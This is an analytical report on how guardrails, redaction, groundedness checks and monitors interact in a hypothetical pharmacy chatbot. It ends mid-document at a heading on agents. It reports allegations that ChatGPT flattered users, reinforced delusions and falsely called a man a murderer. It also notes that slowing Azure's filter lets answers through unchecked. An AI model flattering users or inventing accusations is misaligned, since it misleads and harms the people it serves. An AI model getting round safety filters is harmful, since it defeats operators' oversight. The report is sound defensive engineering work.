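It wouldn't be very difficult for outside evaluators to test how much data misuse monitoring requires. They could mix records of known attacks into realistic traffic, run the monitor with one, seven and 30 days of history, and then repeat the test with scores instead of text. If the monitor caught nearly all the attacks using only scores and a week of history, keeping a 30-day log of everyone's conversations would fail the necessity test in data minimisation. If detection fell sharply, Anthropic's original rule would be much better justified than its customers thought.

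### Age prediction

Protecting children creates a similar conflict. A chatbot can apply stricter rules to users under 18 only if it has some idea of who they are. Asking for a date of birth collects little data, but a 13-year-old can enter a false one.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. A model uses signals such as the account's age, the user's usual active hours, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age to estimate whether the user is under 18. If so, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and depictions of self-harm. Adults wrongly classified as minors can lift the restrictions by proving their age to Persona, an identity-checking company, for example with a selfie.

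Like cross-request monitoring, identifying minors requires a history of behaviour because one message isn't enough. Mistakes lead to more data collection. Suppose that 100,000 of a million accounts belong to minors, and the model identifies 90% of them while wrongly classifying 5% of adults. This protects 90,000 minors but also puts 45,000 adults in the restricted version. If half of those adults object, 22,500 people send a photograph of their face to a company they had no previous dealings with.

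Lowering the threshold would protect more children but send more adults to the identity check. A more accurate model would help both groups, but the obvious way to improve it is to give it more behavioural data. Giving everyone the restricted version would avoid the problem without any data on age, but it would treat every adult as a teenager. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in September 2025 that asking adults for identification compromises their privacy, but argued that the trade-off was worth it.

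That judgement is easier to accept if the company keeps only the result. After the check, the product needs to store only "over 18", and both companies can delete the photograph. The behavioural signals are harder to limit, because the model may need them again if someone else starts using the account.

The medicines assistant can avoid most of this. Paracetamol doses differ for children and adults, so it has to ask who will take the tablets and how old they are. A parent has little reason to lie about that, and the pharmacy can discard the age when the conversation ends.

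## How the checks are ordered and how they interfere with each other

A product that runs a harm filter, a groundedness check and redaction on the same conversation needs a set order for them and a rule for handling conflicting results. The main vendors have made different choices, including some defaults that a pharmacy chain would not expect.

### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

Bedrock runs all the input checks on the customer's message at the same time. If the message passes, the checks run again on the model's answer, along with the grounding check. The grounding check gives one score for whether the answer follows from the source and another for whether it addresses the question. The developer sets a minimum for each. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational products on the newer of the check's two versions. The older version, which is the default, lowers the score for anything the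 source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, so adding "I hope you feel better soon" to a correct answer could lower its score.

AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* explains that the personal data filter can block the whole text or mask each item with a label such as {NAME}. If one check blocks an answer and another masks it, the block takes precedence in practice because no text is left to mask. The built-in categories include names, ages and NHS numbers but not dates of birth, so the pharmacy would have to write its own pattern to detect them.

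Several guardrails can apply to one request, for example one set by head office and one set by the team that built the product. All of them run, and where two cover the same thing the stricter setting applies, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026). This feature left preview in April (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). The rule is easy to understand and makes accidental gaps less likely, but the pharmacy team can't loosen a head-office filter that blocks too many questions about overdoses.

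Setting up the grounding check can accidentally switch off the harm filter and redaction for parts of a request. The developer labels one part as the source and another as the question, and every other filter then skips the labelled parts. If the pharmacy labels Mary Walsh's message only as the question, neither the harm filter nor redaction checks it, and her name goes to the model. If the message is also labelled as text to guard, the other filters check it.

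AWS's *Concepts* describes a separate interface that lets developers write their own rule for conflicting verdicts into their application. The interface returns scores for harm, prompt attacks and personal data but takes no action on them. It doesn't offer the grounding check.

### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft's Azure platform can check the user's message, the data an agent sends to a tool, the tool's response and the final answer. The two tool checks are still in preview. The groundedness and personal data filters run only on the final answer, and both are off by default. A developer can include the groundedness filter in an agent's guardrail, but the setting has no effect.

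Azure's conflict rule is nearly the opposite of Bedrock's. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model underneath it, even for checks that the agent's guardrail doesn't configure. In Microsoft's example, a model has its violence filter set to High and an agent has the same filter set to Low. The agent's messages and answers get the Low setting, and its tool calls get no violence check because nobody configured one. The example is confusing because Microsoft describes Low as flagging everything from low severity upwards, which would make it the strictest level, but calls it the least restrictive in the same table.

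Replacement suits a specialist team that needs looser filters than the rest of its company. For a pharmacy chain, Bedrock's rule is safer because a forgotten setting can't remove a protection that head office thinks is in place.

Google's equivalent, Model Armor, screens prompts and answers for its agent platform. In its blocking mode, it blocks those that contain sensitive data, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. That would suit the medicines assistant poorly, since it would refuse customers who introduce themselves. The integration also can't screen uploaded documents, so a developer has to call Model Armor separately for those.

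### NeMo Guardrails

In NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, the developer decides which checks to run and where. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* sets out five stages: input, retrieval, dialogue, actions and output. The retrieval stage can filter or rewrite documents before they enter the prompt. Bedrock's ready-made document search has no such stage.

Checks can run one after another or in parallel. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* warns against running input checks in parallel if they rewrite the message, because the outcome can depend on which check finishes first. If masking and a harm check start together, the harm check may process the original message, which still contains Mary Walsh's name.

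Running the checks in sequence doesn't solve this by itself. NVIDIA's sample configuration lists a language model check first and masking last, so the checking model receives the name before masking removes it. If an outside company runs that model, the pharmacy has shared the data it meant to protect. Moving masking to the top of the list fixes this.

| | Bedrock | Azure | NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|
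| Before the model | Harm, banned topics, personal data | Harm and prompt attacks | Whatever the developer lists, plus a stage for retrieved documents |
| After the model | The same checks and grounding | Harm, with groundedness and personal data if switched on | Whatever the developer lists |
| Parallel checks | Yes, on the input | Not specified | Optional |
| Which setting or verdict wins | The strictest setting across all guardrails | The agent's guardrail replaces the model's | Any check that blocks stops the answer |

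### Mary Walsh's question, stage by stage

Suppose the pharmacy builds its assistant on Bedrock and follows the order in AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock*. The assistant logs the user in, checks the prompt, retrieves documents and generates an answer, then checks the answer. Mary Walsh sends her question about the daily limit, along with her name, date of birth and diagnosis. The scores below are invented, and the minimum grounding score is 0.7.

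| Stage | What goes in | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Website | Her message and her account | Aged 65, over 50kg, no other paracetamol ordered | Replace the date of birth with her age and add the other two facts |
| 2. Input checks | The rewritten message | Harm 0.02; one name, confidence 0.99 | Mask the name and continue |
| 3. Retrieval | The masked question | NHS passages with the eight-tablet limit and the liver warning | Add them to the prompt |
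| 4. Model | The question and the passages | "With decompensated cirrhosis, the limit is 1 gram twice a day." | Hold the draft |
| 5. Output checks | The draft and the passages | Harm 0.03; no personal data; grounding 0.35 | Block |
| 6. Second retrieval | The same question, with a longer list of approved pages | HSE's guidance on cirrhosis | Run the model again |
| 7. Output checks | The new draft and both sources | Harm 0.03; no personal data; grounding 0.94 | Pass |
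| 8. Display and log | The answer and its citation | The log contains her name and diagnosis | Show the answer |

The draft blocked at stage 5 was correct, but the check worked as intended because the figure isn't on the NHS page. The second search saved the answer but required a second model call. AWS charges for running both the model and the checks, even when a guardrail blocks the result.

At stage 2, the pharmacy has to leave Bedrock's age category switched off, or the filter will mask "65" along with the name. The log at stage 8 is a bigger problem because, if the pharmacy has turned on logging of model requests, Bedrock records the original message even when the guardrail has masked the name. The pharmacy can mask the name in its own software before the message reaches Bedrock, or set up separate masking for the log.

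### When redaction makes a true answer fail

Suppose the assistant can also look up orders, and Mary asks whether anything she bought recently counts towards her limit. Her record shows she ordered co-codamol, which contains paracetamol, on 3 November. The product masks the record before the model receives it, then restores the real details before displaying the answer.

If the groundedness check runs after the product restores the personal details in the answer, it compares "You ordered co-codamol on 3 November" with a source that reads "{NAME} ordered co-codamol on {DATE}". The date is no longer in the source, so the score will probably fall and the product may block a true answer. Names cause the same problem, and doses can too if the detector mistakes a figure for part of an account number.

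The usual fix is to run the check while both texts still contain placeholders and restore the details afterwards. However, the check then can't verify the details that the placeholders replace. If the model picked the wrong order date, {DATE} would still match {DATE}. Numbered placeholders catch most of these errors. The pharmacy could instead give the check the original versions of both texts. This is more accurate, but the check would then process personal data and have to run somewhere the pharmacy trusts.

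Automatic correction can cause the opposite problem. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a summary gives a patient's name as Kevin where the source has Jane, and the correction feature changes it to Jane. That is useful for a hospital letter, but if a product had masked the name in the answer and not in the source, the same feature could put it back.

Redaction should therefore run after any correction, or the product should mask the source too. The risk of running redaction last is that it changes text the groundedness check has already approved. For example, the filter might mask the age limit in "not for children under 10 years" as if it were somebody's age. The pharmacy could send an answer back to the groundedness check whenever redaction changes a sentence with a number in it, which would make a few customers wait another half a second.

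### Checking a whole answer while displaying it

When a product streams an answer, showing it as the model generates it, every output check has to work on fragments. By default, Bedrock holds each fragment until the checks finish. Its asynchronous mode sends the text immediately and checks it in the background, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that masking doesn't work in that mode. This is unavoidable, because the customer can read a name before the filter detects it.

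NeMo has the riskier default. Once a developer turns on checks for streamed answers, the toolkit shows each block of 200 tokens before checking it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. It carries 50 tokens over to the next check so that a sentence split across two blocks still makes sense. Azure offers a similar option, and Microsoft guarantees in *Content streaming* that the warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

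Both windows are longer than many answers about medicines. A 60-word reply is roughly 80 tokens or 350 characters, so the customer could read all of it before any check ran. Smaller blocks help somewhat. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the manual for software that sits between an application and its model, gives 50 tokens as an example and notes that smaller blocks mean more calls to the filter. Kong's software checks only the input by default, so a pharmacy that kept this setting would have no output filter.

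Grounding checks work worst on fragments of an answer, because a claim in one fragment may depend on a name or condition in an earlier one. Bedrock's relevance score treats a whole answer as relevant if any fragment is, so it can't identify a streamed answer as irrelevant until the customer has received all of it.

The fix is to show answers about doses all at once instead of streaming them. At 50 tokens a second, an 80-token answer takes 1.6 seconds to generate, so the customer waits only briefly. Long answers on harmless subjects can still stream, one checked paragraph at a time.

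### What a partial block leaves behind

Cutting off an answer partway can be more dangerous than showing all of it, because models often give the general rule before the exception. If a streamed answer begins "Adults can take up to eight tablets in 24 hours" and a filter stops it before the sentence on cirrhosis, a customer with cirrhosis sees a dose that could hurt her without the warning. NeMo ends a blocked stream with an error message but can't retract the text already sent.

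The problem can also occur without streaming. When Azure's filter stops an answer, the developer normally gets no text, but longer answers occasionally come back in part, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. A status field shows that the filter intervened, and an application that doesn't read it would display the partial answer as if it were complete.

After any block, a product can remove the whole answer from the screen and refer the customer to a pharmacist instead. This discards correct sentences along with the bad one, and some customers will already have read them. A simpler precaution is to instruct the model to put warnings before general limits, so that customers see the warnings first if the answer is cut short. Models don't always follow this instruction, so the pharmacy should do both.

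### Citations that give away what redaction removed

A product can mask a name in its answer and then reveal it in the citation. With each citation, Bedrock's document search returns the raw text of the passage, its metadata and the location of the file. Guardrails don't cover any of these, according to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*. If a member of staff asked about a customer's medicines, the answer might read "{NAME} has a lower limit" above a link to a clinic letter with her full name in it. Even a file name like "mary-walsh-liver-clinic.pdf" might be enough to show who she is and roughly what is wrong with her.

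AWS recommends either redacting documents before they enter the search index or restricting retrieval by role. Redacting early protects every later step, but staff can no longer search for a customer by name. Restricting access by role keeps the documents intact but needs constant upkeep. Neutral file names such as "document 4817" are easy to add, but they remove a clue that helps readers judge the source.

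Masking can also move a citation to the wrong words. Bedrock marks the cited part of an answer by its start and end positions. If the pharmacy's own software then replaces "Mary Walsh" with "{NAME}", the text becomes four characters shorter, and every later citation points four characters too far. One replacement hardly matters, but ten such replacements would shift a later citation by 40 characters, enough to put it on another claim. The software should recalculate the positions after masking.

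According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the guardrails do not check reasoning text, so a product that displays the model's reasoning also needs another way to check that text.

### Sending the question to the open web

Live web search would let the assistant find guidance that the pharmacy hadn't approved in advance, but it sends part of the question to outside companies. A query such as "paracetamol limit decompensated cirrhosis woman 65" is sensitive even without a name. A name from an order record could also end up in a query, because Bedrock's personal data filter doesn't check what a tool returns to the model or what the model then passes to the next tool.

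OpenAI excludes live search from the agreement it signs with healthcare customers, and doesn't offer it for data protected by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A search limited to stored copies of pages can qualify if the customer has zero data retention for both the project and the organisation. Developers can easily get this wrong, because preview versions of the search tool ignore the setting that limits search to stored pages and search the live web. A pharmacy in Britain or Ireland wouldn't be subject to HIPAA but would face the same practical problem, because OpenAI's promises about retention don't bind the outside services that receive the data.

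Stored pages or a fixed list of approved ones avoid most of the exposure. But a stored page can be out of date, which is dangerous if a dose limit has just fallen. A product that needs live search can have a program build the query from a list of medicines and conditions, so that nothing else the customer typed can leave the product, though unusual questions would then get poorer results. For the medicines assistant, a short list of pages that the pharmacy refreshes every night is the better choice.

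### How many good answers the checks stop

Every layer that can block an answer adds its own mistakes. If the layers make their mistakes independently, and f1, f2 and f3 are their false-block rates, then

share of good answers stopped = 1 − (1 − f1) × (1 − f2) × (1 − f3)

If the harm filter wrongly stops 0.05% of good answers, the rate Anthropic measured for its weapons filter, and we assume 3% for the groundedness check and 1% for the personal data filter, the three checks together wrongly stop 1 − 0.9995 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 4.0%, of good answers. If nearly all of the assistant's 2,000 answers a day are good, that is about 80 answers a day. At three minutes a call, a pharmacist would spend about four hours a day on calls with customers whose answers were fine.

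Whether the checks' errors are independent makes little difference here, much less than the choice of which check to improve. If the groundedness check also stopped every good answer that the other two stopped, the total wrongly stopped would be 3%. If no two checks ever stopped the same good answer, it would be 4.05%.

| Change | Good answers stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0% |
| Halve the harm filter's false-block rate | 4.0% |
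| Personal data filter masks and never blocks | 3.0% |
| Halve the groundedness check's false-block rate | 2.5% |
| Two dose sentences must each pass the groundedness check | 6.9% |
| Five sentences must each pass it | 15.0% |

The last two rows assume that the check wrongly fails each sentence 3% of the time. At that rate, requiring every sentence to pass would block about one good answer in seven, many of them because of remarks about food or packaging. This is a good reason to apply the strict rule only to sentences about doses.

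The pharmacy can measure its own rates before launch. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode that records what a guardrail would have done without doing it. At the assumed rates, one day of traffic would produce about 60 false flags from the groundedness check, enough for a rough estimate. The harm filter would produce one a day, so collecting 20 false flags from it would take about 20 days.

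Some setups run the same filter twice on the same text. In LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, the Azure filter may check a message both when it enters the agent and when it enters the model. This adds delay and cost but probably few extra false blocks, because the same classifier will usually give the same result on the same text.

### Delay

Delays add up when checks run in sequence, while checks that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. Suppose that after the model finishes, the harm filter takes 240 milliseconds, the groundedness check 500 and the personal data filter 50. Together they take 790 milliseconds in sequence and 500 in parallel. Running checks in parallel is safe as long as none of them changes the text. If one rewrites it, the others have checked a version that the customer never receives.

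NeMo can also reduce the delay from input checks by letting the model start answering while they run, which NVIDIA calls speculative generation. If the message fails, the system discards the answer. When 2% of requests are unsafe, the other 98% get faster answers, and the company pays for the discarded 2%. The output checks still run afterwards. The feature is experimental and doesn't work with streamed answers, so the toolkit runs the steps in order for those.

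Speculative generation conflicts with redaction because the model starts work on the original message, so it receives Mary Walsh's name before any filter can mask it. NVIDIA avoids this conflict by limiting the feature to checks for harm, off-topic requests and jailbreaks, none of which rewrites the message. A pharmacy that wants both could first mask names with a small detector on its own servers, then start the model and the other input checks at the same time. Masking would add perhaps 50 milliseconds, too short a delay for customers to notice.

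### When a check is unavailable

A check can crash, time out or lose its connection, and the product then has to let the answer through unchecked or withhold it. Azure lets it through and puts an error message in a field that the developer has to look for. Google's agent platform also continues without Model Armor if it can't connect to it. MuleSoft, whose software connects companies' systems, has its own add-on for Bedrock, which by default waits five seconds and then rejects the request, although the customer can set it to let traffic through instead.

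Random failures barely affect safety. If a filter with 95% recall is down 0.1% of the time and lets everything through while it is down, its effective recall falls to 94.9%. Withholding answers when a check fails would also affect few requests. With three checks that each fail 0.1% of the time, the product would refuse about 0.3% of requests, or six a day.

But real outages aren't random. A filter that is down for an hour on a Monday morning leaves every customer in that hour unprotected. Azure also lets answers through when its filter can't finish in time, so an attacker who could slow the filter down, perhaps with very long messages, could get around it. This is a strong argument for withholding unchecked answers wherever a miss could injure someone.

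The right choice also depends on which check has failed. If redaction is down, the product should hold the message, because nobody can recall personal data once another company has it. If the groundedness check is down, the assistant can still answer questions about delivery but should refer questions about doses to a pharmacist. If the harm filter is down, the assistant could still give opening hours from a fixed list, without using a model. For anything else, it could show the branch's phone number and try the filter again a few seconds later.

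## Failures that the layers share and failures that none of them catches

Three layers that each miss one bad answer in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if their failures are independent. This is the usual argument for defence in depth, which means stacking protections so that one can fail without causing a disaster. Nuclear power plants use defence in depth, with surveillance and emergency plans behind the normal controls, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates an attack's chance of success as the product of the layers' miss rates, and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

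Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the layers look for the same failure and make their mistakes independently. Harm filters, citation checks and data limits mostly look for different failures.

### When miss rates multiply

The table assumes that each layer misses 10% of the failures it looks for, independently of the others.

| Answer from the medicines assistant | Layers with something to find | Share that gets through |
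|---|---|---|
| "The limit for adults is eight tablets", to a customer with cirrhosis | Harm filter | 10% |
| "You must take the tablets with food" | Groundedness check | 10% |
| Correct advice that includes another customer's name | Personal data filter | 10% |
| "You can take up to twelve tablets a day" | Harm filter, groundedness check | 1% |
| The twelve-tablet answer with another customer's name | All three | 0.1% |

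Only the harm filter can stop the eight-tablet answer. The answer is true and cited, so adding more groundedness checks would make no difference.

If each layer independently misses 10% of the failures it checks for, and 60% of a product's bad answers fail on one property, 30% on two and 10% on all three, about 6.3% of the bad answers get through (0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.1%). That is 63 times the one in a thousand you get by multiplying all three miss rates for every bad answer, as in the simple argument.

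Even when two checks do look for the same failure, they may miss the same answers. If their miss rates are m1 and m2, and r is the correlation between their misses (0 if the misses are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), then

share that both miss = m1 × m2 + r × √(m1 × (1 − m1) × m2 × (1 − m2))

Two checks that each miss 10% of bad answers jointly miss 1% if the correlation between their misses, r, is 0. If r is 0.5, they jointly miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second check then catches only 45% of what the first one misses, although it catches 90% of bad answers overall. Even an r of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, from 1% to 1.9%.

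Real checks can be about this correlated. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on actions that AI agents might take, including 560 that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these. They both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. If their mistakes had been independent, they would both have missed only 1.1%. A set of 174 hand-written rules missed 13.4% of the actions, but the rules and one of the same judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent.

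Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

The two judges together were worth about 1.3 layers, and the judge combined with the rules was worth about 2.1. Adding more judges helped little. All four judges in the study were together worth about 1.7 layers under a stricter way of scoring.

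The result for the rules is encouraging but uncertain, because it rests on seven joint misses and the study didn't include attackers who adapt to the checks. Yang doesn't claim to have proved independence. A check can also be independent but of little use. The rules missed 53% on a set of cloud-computing actions outside their usual domain.

### Checks built on similar models

A deployer gets less variety than it might expect from using one company's model to answer, another's to judge harm and a third's to check the sources.

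*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, a deployer can therefore expect fewer mistakes but more overlap among those that remain.

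Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task much closer to a groundedness check. Nine models from seven families had to label one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or neither. With an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the panel was worth

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Many of the items were ambiguous enough that human annotators disagreed about them, so the models would probably do better, and share fewer errors, on a question as clear as a tablet limit.

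Using a different type of model doesn't necessarily prevent shared failures. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two specialised judging models made many of the same errors as ordinary language models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found shared blind spots across 18 models from six families. According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a key unanswered question is whether the layers around an AI agent fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

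The pharmacy would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as the simple program that looks for an answer's numbers in the cited passage. That program would flag "twelve" if the page gives eight, however confident and well written the answer is.

### Documents that weaken the model and the filter

Retrieved documents are meant to make answers more reliable, but they can also make the model more likely to give a harmful answer and the filter more likely to miss it.

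The evidence on models comes mainly from *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, the April 2025 study in which Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It tested eleven models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Phi-3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With harmless documents, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.3% to 0.7%. An and colleagues found that even one document could change a model's behaviour, and that unsafe answers spread beyond the risk categories where a model was already weak. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

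Gemma-7B was an apparent exception. It became slightly safer when given harmless documents, but it also refused 22% of ordinary questions whose answers were in the documents, so it was probably safer mostly because it was bad at using them. A deployer who replaced it with a more capable model could lose that gain.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five harm filters on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five retrieved Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed the verdict on 10.9% of the questions on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. For Llama Guard 4, 24% of verdicts changed. When the filters judged answers instead of questions, 8.4% of verdicts changed, and the researchers checked a sample of these changes by hand and found that 64% were from right to wrong. Telling the filters to reason for longer or to take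 account of the added context helped only slightly.

Neither study measured both effects on the same answers, but a rough calculation using Llama-3-8B's figures shows how they could combine. If the filter misses 10% of harmful answers without documents and 15% with them, then out of 10,000 harmful questions, about three harmful answers would get past the filter without retrieval and about 138 with it. Most of the increase comes from the model producing more harmful answers, so a better filter alone wouldn't restore the original level of safety.

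The pharmacy can at least avoid the second effect by giving the output filter only the question and the answer, not the retrieved pages. The pharmacy should then screen the pages separately, because the filter would no longer check them for harmful content.

### One corrupted page, one language, one long conversation

With citations, the model and the groundedness check rely on the same text. If somebody alters the pharmacy's stored copy of the NHS page to read "twelve tablets", the model will probably repeat the figure, the groundedness check will pass it, and the link will lead to the altered copy. Only the harm filter might still flag the answer. More checks against the same copy can't help. The pharmacy needs to restrict who can edit its stored pages and regularly compare them with the originals.

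Language is another shared cause. OpenAI's Privacy Filter misses far more personal data in Turkish than in English, and if the other layers have the same weakness, their misses will pile up on the same customers. Suppose that two checks look for the same failure, that each misses 5% in English and 40% in Turkish, and that they are independent within each language. If 10% of the bad answers are in Turkish, each check misses 8.5% overall. Multiplication gives a joint miss rate of 0.7%, but the true rate is

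0.9 × 5% × 5% + 0.1 × 40% × 40% ≈ 1.8%

The figure for Turkish speakers is 16%. The same cases can be difficult for both checks even if the checks have nothing else in common. Yang ran into this problem when trying to explain why the judges' misses coincided. Shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess, depending on how the study measured it.

The size of the language gap for whole stacks is largely unknown. *RAG-Safety-Bench* and the benchmarks in *A Statistical Framework* are only in English.

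A long conversation can also defeat several checks at once. If Mary Walsh mentions her cirrhosis in her first message and asks about the dose 40 messages later, checks that receive only the latest exchange lack the one fact that makes eight tablets dangerous. The harm filter then has no basis for blocking "You can take eight tablets", and neither does a groundedness check that would otherwise have rejected the answer as unsupported for someone with liver disease.

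Long inputs may themselves make models less safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite earlier research in which language models were worse at spotting harmful content in long texts and more likely to answer harmful questions after reading them. In their own experiment, however, adding random, irrelevant documents produced the safest answers, so length can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, the product can address the problem by keeping a short list of the facts that affect safety, such as diagnosis, age and weight, and supplying it to every check that needs it. It can then delete the list when the conversation ends.

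### A false accusation that fails on all three properties

Some answers are harmful, unsupported and careless with personal data at the same time. One led noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, to file a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He has never been charged with a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, and was close on the age gap between them.

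The story could have ruined his reputation, no source supported it, and it attached real details of a private family to an invented crime. Treating the third of these breaches as a failure of data minimisation is an interpretation, as noyb's complaint relies only on the GDPR's accuracy principle and doesn't mention data minimisation.

If a user asks about a man by name and the model falsely says he committed murder, the answer breaches the rules of all three layers, but they could all miss it for lack of a source. A harm filter can't tell from the text whether it is defamation or an accurate summary of a murder trial. If the model answered from memory, a groundedness check has no source to use. A personal data filter that allows any name the user typed would allow his. Searching before answering would give the first two checks a source to compare the answer with, and a product could refuse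 to make serious claims about a named person unless it finds one.

ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, and noyb attributes this to the chatbot's access to the web, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. After an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but couldn't correct the data. Blocking stops one harmful answer without removing whatever in the model produced it. In Holmen's case, noyb wants the data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and it suggests a fine.

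The complaint was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing, according to noyb's case page. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority by June 2025. There is also a legal question about whether invented statements count as personal data. In an October 2026 analysis, *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen argues that this depends on whether the statements appear fictional or factual. An answer that gives a man's full name, his town and the length of his sentence appears factual.

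### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Other failures can pass all three layers even if each works as designed. Suppose a customer writes that he took twelve paracetamol tablets yesterday, feels fine and wants to know whether he should take the next ones with food. The assistant replies that he can take them with or without food and that the limit is eight in 24 hours. Both statements are true and harmless in themselves, and both appear on the NHS page. But the reply doesn't tell him to get medical help immediately, although an overdose can damage the liver before a person feels ill.

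Omissions like this seem to be the main danger in medical answers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 real requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Expert doctors rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical search tools. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

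*IatroBench* (2026), which scores harm from omission and harm from bad advice separately, supports the same conclusion. The six models it tested averaged between 0.79 and 2.28 for omission, and none scored above 0.61 for bad advice. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for bad advice, so a developer who looked only at harmful statements would have thought it very safe.

The missing safeguard is a completeness check. A pharmacist would list the points that an answer to each type of question must include, and the product would withhold any answer that omits a required point. For a question that mentions more than eight tablets in a day, the only required point might be to get urgent medical help. Specific lists are probably better than a general instruction to be thorough. When Wu and colleagues used prompts that encouraged complete answers, the general models improved but the clinical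 tools got worse.

Such a check can fail because the product must first identify the type of question. "Can I take them with food?" would get the list for food unless the software also detects the twelve tablets.

### Sources that were right when the product copied them

If health authorities lowered the paracetamol limit tomorrow, the groundedness check would still pass answers based on the pharmacy's old copy of the page. A harm filter would probably pass them too, because the old limit was standard advice when its developers trained it.

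The number of wrong answers depends on how often the pharmacy updates its copy. If 2,000 customers a day ask about doses and the pharmacy updates its copy every 30 days, a change will go unnoticed for an average of 15 days, which is about 30,000 answers. With nightly updates, the average falls to half a day and 1,000 answers.

The safeguard here is a freshness rule. Every source has an expiry date, and the assistant stops using it for dose advice after that date. Refreshing a source doesn't help if the official page is behind the latest safety warning, so the pharmacy also needs a named pharmacist who receives these warnings and can withdraw a page at once. If someone forgets to renew a source, every dose question will go to the pharmacists, but that is much better than giving thousands of people an outdated dose limit.

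### Delusion and dependence over many conversations

A reply can be kind, accurate and private, and still be part of a harmful pattern. If a customer believes that her neighbours are tampering with her tablets, it is reasonable to tell her once, "That sounds frightening, and you know your own situation best." After 200 such replies over two months, she may be surer of her belief and have stopped talking to her doctor.

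US states have made accusations of this kind against OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in state court, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026) adds the allegation that ChatGPT fosters emotional dependence. The suits rely on consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

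These are allegations. OpenAI responds that it has built age-specific protections that many other products lack, but acknowledges that no system is perfect. The allegations also describe different technical problems. A filter on single answers could catch instructions for an attack and some dangerous medical advice. It is much less likely to catch dependence, which may not be visible in any single answer.

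Some independent research suggests that long personal conversations affect models as well as users. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite 2026 research in which models drifted from their usual assistant manner during conversations such as therapy sessions, even though the content wasn't harmful.

A monitor for this problem would have to assess whole conversations, and for some users several weeks of them. It could check for growing isolation, repeated agreement with an implausible belief, or a sharp rise in hours of use, and then change how the model responds or suggest contacting a person. Like misuse monitoring, it conflicts with deleting messages after use.

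Some protection is possible with much less data. OpenAI's statement mentions break reminders, which need little more than a timer. A limit on conversation length would inconvenience few users of the medicines assistant, since questions about paracetamol rarely take 200 messages.

### Agents that act

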